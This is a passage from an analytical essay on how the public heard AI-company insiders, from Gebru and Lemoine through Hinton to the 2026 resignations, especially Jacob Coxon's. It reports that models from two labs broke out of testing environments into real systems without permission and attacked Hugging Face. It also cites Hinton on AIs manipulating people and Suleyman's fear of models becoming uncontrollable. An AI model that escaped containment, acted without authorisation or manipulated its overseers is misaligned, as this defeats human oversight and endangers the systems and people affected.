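Outside the company, Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist* called her claim that Google fired her a lie and complained that newspapers had portrayed her as a hero for it. Sympathetic outlets simplified the story in her favor. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) introduced her as someone Google had fired for writing a paper, leaving out her conditions for staying and her email to colleagues.

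The signatures are weaker evidence of a split than their number suggests. The letter's web address included the slogan "Believe Black Women", and people could sign it out of anger at a dismissal, a secret review or Google's treatment of Black employees, without having any opinion about language models. Simonite found that even people who thought Gebru had behaved badly for a corporate researcher considered Google's response ham-handed. Lemoine was asking people to accept that a program had feelings, which was much harder.

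Her dismissal also lowered trust in the researchers who stayed. Some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal asked company researchers to disclose who had vetted their work. Deborah Raji, a researcher Gebru had encouraged early in her career, concluded that real accountability had to come from outside the companies. People who agreed with Raji found an insider easier to believe once she had left, whatever kind of harm she then alleged.

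### What ethics researchers made of Lemoine's claim

Gebru and Mitchell used Lemoine's claim as proof of their own warning about fluent text rather than defending him as a fellow dissident, even though Google had pushed them out and had just put him on leave. In *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, published in the Washington Post six days after the newspaper broke his story, Gebru and Mitchell (2022) wrote that they were not surprised.

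They wrote little about Lemoine himself and much more about the people they thought had misled him. Leaders in the field had described systems as "slightly conscious", and Agüera y Arcas had called LaMDA an "artificial cerebral cortex". They argued that such talk draws attention away from measurable faults. In one study, for example, GPT-3 completed "Two Muslims walked into a" with something violent 66 times out of 100. They also argued that such talk protects the company, because any wrongdoing by a "sentient" product looks like the work of an independent being, but regulators can only act against the people who made it.

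The argument about responsibility is the better of the two. It holds even if nobody was distracted, and would still hold if a future system did have feelings.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who had organised protests against its military work, told VICE that the sentience debate felt like a "well-calibrated distraction". She resented having to refute nonsense while AI companies gained control of basic infrastructure. "Calibrated" suggests that somebody designed the distraction. That is hard to reconcile with Google's decisions to deny the sentience claim, suspend the man who made it and then fire him, though the company may still have benefited from the public's amazement.

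Among these critics, Lemoine's mistake made Gebru more credible. VICE's writer agreed with her that the affair proved exactly what the paper had warned about. The discounting view predicts instead that one insider's error would make another less credible.

The response to Lemoine's complaint about bias in the chatbot fits less well with the view that audiences split by the kind of harm alleged. He made the complaint after his dismissal, when he no longer cared about convincing the public that the chatbot was sentient, Fortune reported. If the kind of harm determined who listened, ethics researchers had every reason to support him, but the complaint drew far less notice than the sentience claim they had mocked. Perhaps the earlier ridicule had made people less willing to listen to him, or perhaps he was only repeating, with less evidence, what Gebru's team had already published.

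### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023). The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" to support its warning about risks to humanity.

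The letter infuriated Gebru, Bender and Mitchell. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper," Gebru wrote, as the Mail & Guardian reported, and Bender called the letter a "hot mess" of hype. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". A few days later the four women named on the paper replied jointly. DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded after leaving Google, summarised the reply in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, saying that the harms are already here and follow from what people and companies do, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

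They also distrusted the letter's sponsors. Elon Musk's foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making the foundation its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, complained that hypothetical long-term risks distract from regulation and enforcement that people need now.

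This exchange supports the split view better than the reception of Lemoine does. "Stochastic Parrots" had urged developers to weigh the costs before building and to look for research directions other than ever larger models. A pause on larger models would have partly served those aims, but its authors rejected the letter because of the reasons it gave and the people who gave them. They also objected that the letter cited their paper for a view it opposes, but that objection would not have required them to propose an alternative programme for regulators.

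### Hinton's remark and the answers to it

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 and told CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" on machines that might get control over people, as Korn reported. When the interviewer asked about Gebru, he said her concerns were rather different from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. West Hawaii Today (2023) printed the exchange in an opinion piece by Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University.

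Hosseini thought Hinton had the ranking backwards, because Gebru had named specific faults and proposed remedies, whereas Hinton made a vague prediction and doubted that anyone could solve the problem. Unlike a whistleblower, Hinton also disclosed nothing about what went on inside Google. Mitchell was upset that he had kept quiet during his decade of influence at the company, especially when it forced Gebru out. In reply, she told the Associated Press that it was "a privilege" to jump past discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about something farther off (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). Some readers denied that the two sets of concerns differed. One reader quoted by The Daily Dot thought Hinton was raising the same concerns for which Google had silenced Gebru's team.

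Whittaker was harsher in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, where she called Hinton's interviews a "redemption tour" by someone who had not shown up when others took risks. She took his remark to mean that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were not existential to *him*.

Most of these complaints are about priorities and past conduct. A person can fully accept Hinton's warning and still think that he should have supported Gebru, or that discrimination needs attention sooner. Only some of the critics, including Whittaker, disputed the warning itself. When an interviewer asked her whether people should worry about AI coming to life and wiping out humanity, she answered that there was no evidence that large models "have the spark of consciousness", and compared the fear to children scaring one another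 with ghost stories. But Hinton's argument does not depend on consciousness, because a system could outwit people without feeling anything.

Whittaker's answer makes the same claim about Hinton that Gebru and Mitchell had made about Lemoine, that a fluent machine had tricked him into seeing someone there. This is the clearest sign in the exchange that the sentience debate affected how people heard a later insider, but it is not proof. Whittaker did not mention Lemoine, the interviewer's phrase "come to life" invited her answer, and "Stochastic Parrots" had described the illusion before Lemoine tested LaMDA.

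### Why some people put extinction risk first

People who rank extinction first need not think that bias is trivial. Their usual argument multiplies how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is:

expected deaths = probability of extinction × number of people alive

With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent probability of human extinction means 80 million expected deaths, more than almost any present harm could cause. At one in a million, the figure falls to 8,000, and the harms from bias, surveillance and military use could be as serious. The two sides disagree about this probability, which nobody can measure by counting past cases, and neither is callous about the harm it ranks lower.

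There are two further reasons to act early. Societies can repair much of the damage that biased software does, even if they often fail to, whereas nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. Precautions may also take years to develop. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton thought the danger was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now", though he considered a pause unrealistic.

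Whittaker's main reassurance was that people can still unplug the servers. Hinton countered, in remarks at an MIT conference reported by O'Brien, that machines that have read every novel and all of Machiavelli will know how to manipulate people. Even if they cannot pull levers themselves, he said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". Whether unplugging would work depends on how persuasive and capable the systems become, and neither Whittaker nor Hinton offered evidence on that.

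Some prominent people took both present and future harms seriously. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the Turing Award with Hinton (not the Samy Bengio who managed Gebru), had warned for years about biased data, lost jobs and automated weapons. He told the Associated Press that short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious. At the end of that month, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement placed AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi reported, and did not mention present harms.

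Ethics researchers were not the only people who called the warnings a distraction. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, in which Hinton had invested, said that talk of extinction harmed practical policy work. An executive who sells language models has commercial reasons to prefer that view, just as other executives may have reasons to encourage the fear. Present harms were plainly still on the agenda that week, when the White House called in AI executives to discuss near-term and long-term risks together and European lawmakers were speeding up their own rules. But one week is little evidence of whether the warnings crowded out other subjects.

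### Gebru's case against extinction talk in 2026

By 2026 the heads of several AI companies were warning of catastrophe, and Gebru argued that the warnings served them. In an October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent. She said they wanted to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), an edition of the same interview, quotes her calling this "a ploy for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules that should restrain them.

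She had made the point about liability more vividly in WIRED the month before, asking "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" in a passage that Moskovitz (2026) posted on Mastodon. When a bridge falls, she argued, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient. She was applying the argument about responsibility from her 2022 article with Mitchell to companies that report their models "going rogue". The argument is convincing about who should be held liable, but it is a weaker reason to think the danger is small. Unlike a bridge, an AI agent has a task to carry out, and it may take steps towards that task that its builders neither wanted nor foresaw. An unreliable system can also be capable enough to do great damage.

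In May, Bender told the BBC that companies were making unsubstantiated claims of power and saying "look over here" to hide environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves data centres and AI weapons out of the discussion. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asked on his podcast whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Most of the quotations in this record from 2022 to 2026 come from Gebru, Mitchell, Bender and Whittaker, and a quarrel among a few dozen well-known people can look like a divided public.

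The blogger Scott Alexander answered the charges that October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued that experts without company ties are just as worried, citing a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. He added that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed, and that the warnings would make an incredibly dumb corporate plot.

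Alexander's point about timing is good evidence that the leaders believe what they say. It does not answer Gebru's complaint, because an executive can sincerely fear extinction and also lobby for rules that suit the company. The regulatory capture Alexander describes would allow a few well-connected firms to build AI and ban all others from doing so, while Gebru mainly worries about firms escaping laws that already apply to them. Her complaint does not show that the warnings are false, and it applies poorly to insiders who, like Coxon, have resigned and given up their shares.

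### Two resignations from Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She grew uneasy when she learned of Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and weapons makers. In April 2026 Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, and the next day she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her with researchers who had quit over fears that AI might someday turn against humanity. The Intercept, which published his report, wrote in its subheading that she had left over current contracts, "not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse".

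Liguori's resignation letter is harder to classify. She told colleagues that racing to deploy "agentic" AI, systems that carry out tasks on their own, was a terrible idea in present society and would be a net evil. Someone who feared extinction could have written that too. The phrase about speculative fears came from The Intercept.

Alex Turner is even harder to classify, because he worked on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced systems under control. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, which he posted that July, describes a long campaign inside the company against its Pentagon deal. He was already troubled by Google's part in the supply chain for immigration enforcement agencies, whose officers had killed at least two people in January. He drafted a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts, had experts in military and surveillance law review it, and made his case to Jeff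 Dean over lunch, but Google still signed the deal.

Turner also tried to enlist famous researchers at a conference, including Yoshua Bengio, and titled one section of his account "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI". Whittaker had made a similar complaint about Hinton, that eminent people speak freely about the distant future but keep quiet when a colleague takes a risk over something happening now. Turner expected readers to ask whether any of this affected existential risk, so he evidently thought some of them would want concern about a present harm justified in those terms.

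By October he was again on the other side of the supposed divide between kinds of harm. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) grouped him with Coxon and Kokotajlo in its report on a New York City hearing, where former insiders warned that humanity may lose control of AI.

Liguori and Turner worked for the same company and objected to its dealings with the same military. One news outlet presented Liguori as the alternative to the doomsayers, while another listed Turner among them. This is some evidence that journalists sort insiders into camps even when they have the same grievance, though Turner's place in the list also reflects the subject of the hearing. The two resignations are poor evidence that insiders sort themselves into these camps. Military use has brought the two sides together before. Whittaker organised against Project Maven, Google's earlier contract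 to analyse drone footage, and Gebru signed a letter against it with more than 1,000 other researchers.

### Other explanations for the contrast

Gebru and Lemoine differed in more than the harm they alleged, and the difference in their evidence probably explains most of why people signed in support of her but joked about him. Outsiders could check her claims about language models, but nobody could check his claims about LaMDA's feelings. The same difference explains why Hosseini preferred her to Hinton. It does not explain why Lemoine's complaint about bias, which outsiders could have checked, received little attention.

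Professional standing helps an insider get heard, but it has less effect on who objects. Gebru was already well known for her tests of facial analysis software and had helped to organise the field's main conference on fairness, so many who signed her letter would have known her or her work. Few people outside Google had heard of Lemoine. Hinton had more standing than either of them, and he got worldwide coverage without revealing anything about Google's systems, but his eminence made Mitchell and Whittaker angrier.

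Whittaker believes that race and gender decided who got a hearing. In her account, women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, gave the earliest and most specific warnings, but the public took notice only when it could say "we're hearing it from the father". This fits the comparison between Gebru and Hinton fairly well, although Gebru had also received plenty of press coverage. It does not fit the comparison between Gebru and Lemoine, because experts mocked Lemoine, a man, while thousands of people supported Gebru, a Black woman. Race and gender also affected Gebru's support directly, since some people signed in her support because they saw discrimination, while others at Google found her tiring for raising it.

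The kind of harm alleged is hard to separate from politics, because complaints about race, labour and war already divide left from right. An audience that sorted insiders by party would therefore look much like one that sorted them by harm. The members of Congress who defended Gebru were Democrats, and in 2026 she made her case on Democracy Now! and in Truthout, both left-wing outlets. Turner's case separates the two a little, because Stan grouped him with people who fear losing control of AI even though his objections to the Pentagon and to immigration enforcement are common on the left.

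Finally, Gebru's case looked to some people like a workplace dispute. Dean's version was about deadlines, missing references and an email, and anyone who accepted it could dismiss the paper without reading it. The dispute also won her support from people who cared more about how Google treats its staff than about language models. Lemoine's dispute with Google involved a suspension, a lawyer and a dismissal, but it won him no comparable support from his colleagues. They seem to have needed some reason to think the complaint was sound, or to trust the person making it, before they objected to how Google had handled it.

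## The view that the damage was small or did not last

Less than eleven months after Lemoine's story appeared, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and got worldwide coverage for his warning about AI. This would be surprising if the public had stopped listening to Google's staff. If the earlier episodes did little damage, insiders should have had a fair hearing in both 2023 and 2026, whereas their reception should have improved over time if the damage was real but wore off. The clearest recovery is in the standing of AI sentience as a subject, which is different from insiders regaining credibility.

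### AI consciousness becomes a research subject

Pass is affiliated with PRISM, one of several organisations that now study AI sentience. In *The LaMDA Moment*, written three years after the affair, Pass recalls that in 2022 it looked like a possible disaster for serious research. The field grew anyway, and Pass points to a centre at New York University, the research group Eleos AI, and Anthropic's hiring of its first AI welfare researcher in October 2024.

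Interest in whether AI could be conscious survived the ridicule of Lemoine's claim. In July 2026 the Washington Post, which had broken his story, covered the big technology companies' interest in whether chatbots have emotions. Syzov, citing that article, writes that Google and Anthropic now openly study whether AI could be conscious. Lucius Caviola, the Cambridge professor who recalled that everyone had thought Lemoine was crazy, said the question was becoming less strange. Earlier that year he had launched a research programme on it with money from private donors. An online guide he helped compile lists at least 46 organisations in the field, including university centres, fellowships, courses and media outlets. The compilers have an interest in a large total, and without a comparable count for 2022 the figure does not measure growth.

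More strikingly, Google DeepMind itself gave the Cambridge academic Henry Shevlin a new post titled "Philosopher" in May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*. His work covers machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and preparation for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Shevlin (2026) lists the job on his CV next to his post at a Cambridge research centre.

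Three months before he started, Shevlin had an experience a little like Lemoine's. Faisal (2026) retells it in *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious*, drawing on a Financial Times profile. An AI agent that a Stanford student had set up to do its own research emailed Shevlin about his argument that people may never be able to tell whether an AI is conscious. The agent, which used the name Aris, wrote that it did not know whether there was "something it's like to be me". Shevlin replied, but Aris soon reached the limit on how much text it could process. Shevlin did not conclude that Aris was a person. He puts the odds that existing models have some form of consciousness at roughly 20 percent, and warns that chatbots resemble people so closely that treating them as people is often the easiest way to predict what they will do. Faisal adds that prominent AI and technology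 companies now employ at least a dozen academic philosophers full-time.

Eminent people outside the companies have also taken up the idea. In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that Claude may be conscious, according to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026). Osmar (2026), in *I Believe They're Already Conscious*, attributes the words in that title to Hinton and remarks that people who would normally ridicule the idea tend to listen when Hinton speaks. Osmar writes for a website that promotes the idea, so the remark may be partly wishful. If the remark is right, a former Google employee can now say much of what Lemoine said without losing his reputation, although Hinton's was already far greater than Lemoine's. Lemoine himself has gained some sympathy. The French novelist Hecht (2026), in *IA quelqu’un ?*, writes that he feels close to Lemoine because he once felt the same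 vertigo while talking to ChatGPT.

Others remain as scornful as the critics of 2022. In *Sentient AI's Bigfoot Era Could Arrive at Any Moment*, Pearl (2026) calls sentient AI a cryptid, a creature like Bigfoot that has believers but no good evidence. His example is a campaigner for AI rights who began to suspect that ChatGPT was sentient when its voice version laughed at his joke. Toohey (2026), in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, summarises a more careful case that the science-fiction writer made in the Atlantic. A language model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, but nobody thinks it has created two conscious men. Chiang argues that nothing fundamental changes when the prompt instead names a helpful chatbot and a user, and a human types the user's lines, so the chatbot is as fictional as Caesar. Syzov reports that neuroscientists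 are generally sceptical too.

Within the industry, the dispute is now about what companies should teach their models. Yildirim (2026), in *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, accused Anthropic in September 2026 of training Claude to believe that it is conscious and entitled to rights. Suleyman thinks this could make AI impossible to control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said earlier that year that he was open to the idea that AI could become conscious. Two of the industry's leaders were divided over AI consciousness, a belief that Google could treat in 2022 as one engineer's mistake.

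### Why the revival does not vindicate Lemoine

The question has become more respectable, but none of these developments produced new evidence about LaMDA. Shevlin's 20 percent estimate concerns the models of 2026. Even if it applied to LaMDA, it would not justify Lemoine's certainty, and his transcript remains weak evidence. Companies also have reasons to study the question whatever the answer is. Their customers grow attached to chatbots, and Caviola expects a muddled public dispute in which people's own conversations with chatbots count for more than scientific findings.

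Google has not reversed itself either. It said it dismissed Lemoine for breaking its policies on employment and data security, and one of the executives who rejected his claim was publicly interested in machine consciousness at the time. Rejecting Lemoine's evidence is consistent with later paying a philosopher to look for better evidence.

Pass thinks the affair mattered, whether or not Lemoine was correct, because it showed how unprepared everyone was. Google made the system, employed the man who raised the alarm, and was the only institution in a position to judge his claim. Pass wants independent bodies to make such judgments, as they already do in some areas of AI safety. Shevlin's appointment does not meet that demand, since he works for the company whose products he would be assessing.

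Pass also credits the affair with starting the most sustained public discussion of AI sentience up to that time, so Lemoine may have helped the subject as well as hurt it. His effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which soon gave millions of people direct experience with a chatbot and reason to wonder about it themselves.

The revival shows that the damage to the subject faded within about four years. It is much weaker evidence that trust in insiders recovered, because the people who made the subject respectable were mostly professors and famous scientists who had built their reputations on other work. An unknown engineer who claimed today that a chatbot was sentient might fare no better than Lemoine did.

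### Hinton in 2023 and the insiders of 2024

Hinton is the strongest single example supporting the view that the damage was small from the start. He came from the same company as Lemoine, he spoke while the LaMDA affair was recent, and reporters brought up both Lemoine and Gebru. He had previously thought that general AI was decades away but had changed his mind, and Lichtenberg reports that he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent.

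Lichtenberg argues that Hinton's warning had to succeed on its own merits. In May 2023 most people were still astonished by ChatGPT, and there was no public backlash against AI for him to draw on. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon joined him in signing the statement on extinction, and the ethics researchers who criticized him objected mainly to his priorities and his earlier silence.

However, Hinton was not a typical insider, since he was already famous among AI researchers. Listeners who had learned to distrust Google engineers could have made an exception for him. His case shows only that the LaMDA affair did not stop a very eminent person from being heard.

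The insiders of May and June 2024 were less famous. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, resigned the same month. Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw these departures as an internal corporate story because the board had fired and reinstated Sam Altman six months earlier.

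The "right to warn" letter followed in June. Its 13 signatories, some of them anonymous, named dangers from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction. Endorsements from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the signatories some of the standing that Lemoine had lacked, and they may have needed it. Sherwood News complained that the letter lacked specifics, but any editor might make that complaint about people bound by confidentiality agreements, with or without remembering LaMDA.

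### The departures of February 2026

Two years later, several researchers who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic quit within about a week, Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up*. Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic's safeguards team, wrote that "the world is in peril". His post got roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, an audience about a sixth the size of Leike's.

Leike drew a bigger audience than Sharma, even though Leike spoke less than two years after Lemoine and Sharma almost four. This counts against the idea that distrust of insiders was steadily wearing off. The comparison is imperfect, since Leike's post had longer to collect views, OpenAI was the more famous company in 2024, and Sharma's warning was vague. But if fading memories of LaMDA had strongly affected who got heard, one would expect to see at least some sign of it here.

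The departing researchers' colleagues mostly kept quiet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, describes silence from inside the companies as the normal response to such resignations. Readers had to judge each departing researcher with little help from anyone who had worked with them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In seven posts he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and builds its own successors. He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he suggested that a temporary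 ban on improving models might be necessary.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. He had little firsthand evidence of misconduct. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but was worried about what the race would make it do later. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which slightly weakens the argument that he had nothing to gain, although a warning that hurts the whole industry would hurt those shares too.

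The episode stood out because of how people still working at Anthropic responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Marks as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

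Anthropic's official statement was blander and praised the company's safeguards, according to paddo. But on 12 September Amodei published an essay supporting slower development, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Altman also supported slowing down that weekend. Neither man proposed a halt. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing does not mean stopping training, and paddo complains that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon.

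That complaint has some merit. Anthropic has always presented itself as the company that takes the danger seriously, so Coxon's description of its staff as frightened people who feel obliged to go on fits its own account of why it exists. The investor Azeem Azhar, quoted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026), proposed a stricter test. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Azhar said that if it was honest, it would disclose the risk in the document that companies must first file with American regulators.

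Politicians responded within two days. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill he had already been drafting, which would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Lichtenberg notes that none of the earlier insiders had drawn such a quick response from both American parties.

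### How many people saw it, and what the coverage left out

On the evening of Wednesday 9 September, about a day after Coxon posted his announcement, Mills reported that it had over 115 million views. By 13 September, according to paddo, it had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), said that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. That overstates what the number means by treating views as people. A view is one appearance of a post on a screen, and the same person can account for several.

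The gap between the two posts is smaller in reposts than in views. About one view in 200 of Sharma's post led to a repost, against about one in 1,000 for Coxon's. The two counts cover different lengths of time, and people also repost things they despise. But the comparison gives no reason to think that Coxon's average viewer was more impressed than Sharma's. Far more people saw Coxon's post, including many who had no previous interest in the subject.

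This coverage hardly mentions Lemoine or Gebru. Huamani, Mills and paddo mention neither, and Lichtenberg's list of earlier warnings omits both. The Daily Wire's commentary is an exception. Nikitas (2026), in a Greek article that discussed Coxon alongside nine other researchers who had resigned, warned readers against treating them as one group with one demand, because some feared future systems, some objected to how people use current tools, and some wanted researchers to be free to speak in public.

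Most of these writers, then, saw other researchers who had quit over safety as the obvious comparison for Coxon, as one would expect whether or not the writers remembered Lemoine.

### Why Coxon's posts spread when others had not

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes a newsletter about the field, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He writes that people had been giving warnings for years, but the alarm died out within their own community because the rest of the world didn't care much about AI. In his account, that changed in 2026. Coxon then happened to give a warning, with no idea of what would follow, and fear spread because it is the simplest story and the hardest to look away from.

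Several events had already primed people to respond to Coxon's post. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations. By Nolan's count, more than 1,300 AI company employees signed the July letter asking for ways to slow the automation of AI research. There were also advances that could impress anyone. In the week before Coxon resigned, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. On the day he posted, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

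Lambert also describes ordinary publicity work. Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive story, and Lambert suspects he told campaigners of his plans beforehand and asked them to spread the word. According to paddo, the newspaper published 18 minutes before the first post, and three AI policy accounts shared it within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee behind the 2024 letter, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert sees nothing sinister in this and believes nobody involved expected such a large audience.

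Lichtenberg gives more weight to anger about data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Most Americans came to oppose them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and opposition had hardened by September. Paddo credits Coxon's colleagues, whose replies turned one man's claim into something closer to a disclosure.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. Colleagues' replies cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the people who read them found them through Coxon's post. Paddo also lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the insiders who backed Coxon up, but Deutscher dates a public appeal by Pachocki to the Sunday before the resignation, so his concern was not simply a response to it. The data-centre explanation is also incomplete, because a person can oppose a noisy building that raises electricity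 bills without worrying about extinction, and Lichtenberg offers no evidence that the people who objected to data centres were the ones who read Coxon.

None of the three writers suggests that Coxon did well because people had forgotten Lemoine or forgiven him.

### What the colleagues confirmed

Lemoine's colleagues ignored his appeal, while Coxon got public support from senior people within a day. The two men made different kinds of claim, so these responses don't show that insiders became more credible between 2022 and 2026. Coxon said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks, who build AI, confirmed this about themselves when they said they believed it. No colleague could confirm Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, because none knew what, if anything, LaMDA felt.

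Their agreement is weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement. Such estimates are also not new. Nolan points to a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, conducted in the same year as the LaMDA affair, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Over the following four years, researchers' opinions seem to have changed less than the public's willingness to listen to them.

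That only slightly supports the view that the earlier damage was small. It suggests that the public ignored a widespread belief among researchers for years. This may have been because of a distrust of insiders that began with Lemoine, or because, as Lambert proposes, most people weren't thinking about AI at all.

### The people who dismissed the warning

Some powerful people in Coxon's audience rejected what he said. On 14 September President Donald Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he was mainly responding to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who wanted more government oversight. Trump accused critics of AI and data centres of a conspiracy that pleased only China, and said that the one guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia,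 took a call from Trump during a podcast interview that day, and they agreed that there was too much alarmism.

Trump supported his charge by comparing the warnings to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. Lemoine's mistake about a chatbot would have been a convenient example, but Trump's supporters were already familiar with the climate comparison. Huang sells chips, and a slowdown would reduce his sales. Both men would have had equally strong reasons to reject the warnings if Lemoine had never worked at Google.

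Some of Coxon's critics attacked him personally. They examined the details of his account on X and argued about how long he had worked at Anthropic. He said four months, while some of them said six weeks. Lambert thought this was useless and believed Coxon was sincere.

Lambert himself discounts insiders as a group. He writes that many employees of the leading companies, and of Anthropic above all, are out of touch and work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes seriously the chance of attacks on infrastructure or biological disasters. He also doubts that self-improving AI will advance as explosively as the companies' researchers expect, because human bottlenecks remain and models are still weak at some kinds of reasoning. He grants that these insiders have predicted the technology's progress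 better than he has, and he discounts their forecasts because of what he learned from talking to them, not because of Lemoine's claim.

### The comparison nobody can make

Lichtenberg describes two processes that can produce a big audience without much conviction. In an availability cascade, a claim starts to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. In an information cascade, people see others endorse a claim and copy them without weighing the evidence. In either case, a small accident at the start, such as which account shares a post first, can determine which of two similar warnings spreads.

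Even as a measure of attention, the record lacks the one figure that matters most, the audience that the same insiders would have had if nothing had happened at Google:

observed audience = audience without the episodes × (1 − discount)

There is no record of how large later insiders' audiences would have been without the distrust left over from 2022. If that distrust reduced every later insider's audience by a third, then without it Coxon would have had about 170 million views on 9 September instead of 115 million, and Sharma 1.5 million instead of 1 million. The story of those months would have been the same. Everything that happened to Coxon is therefore compatible with a substantial and lasting loss of audience due to distrust.

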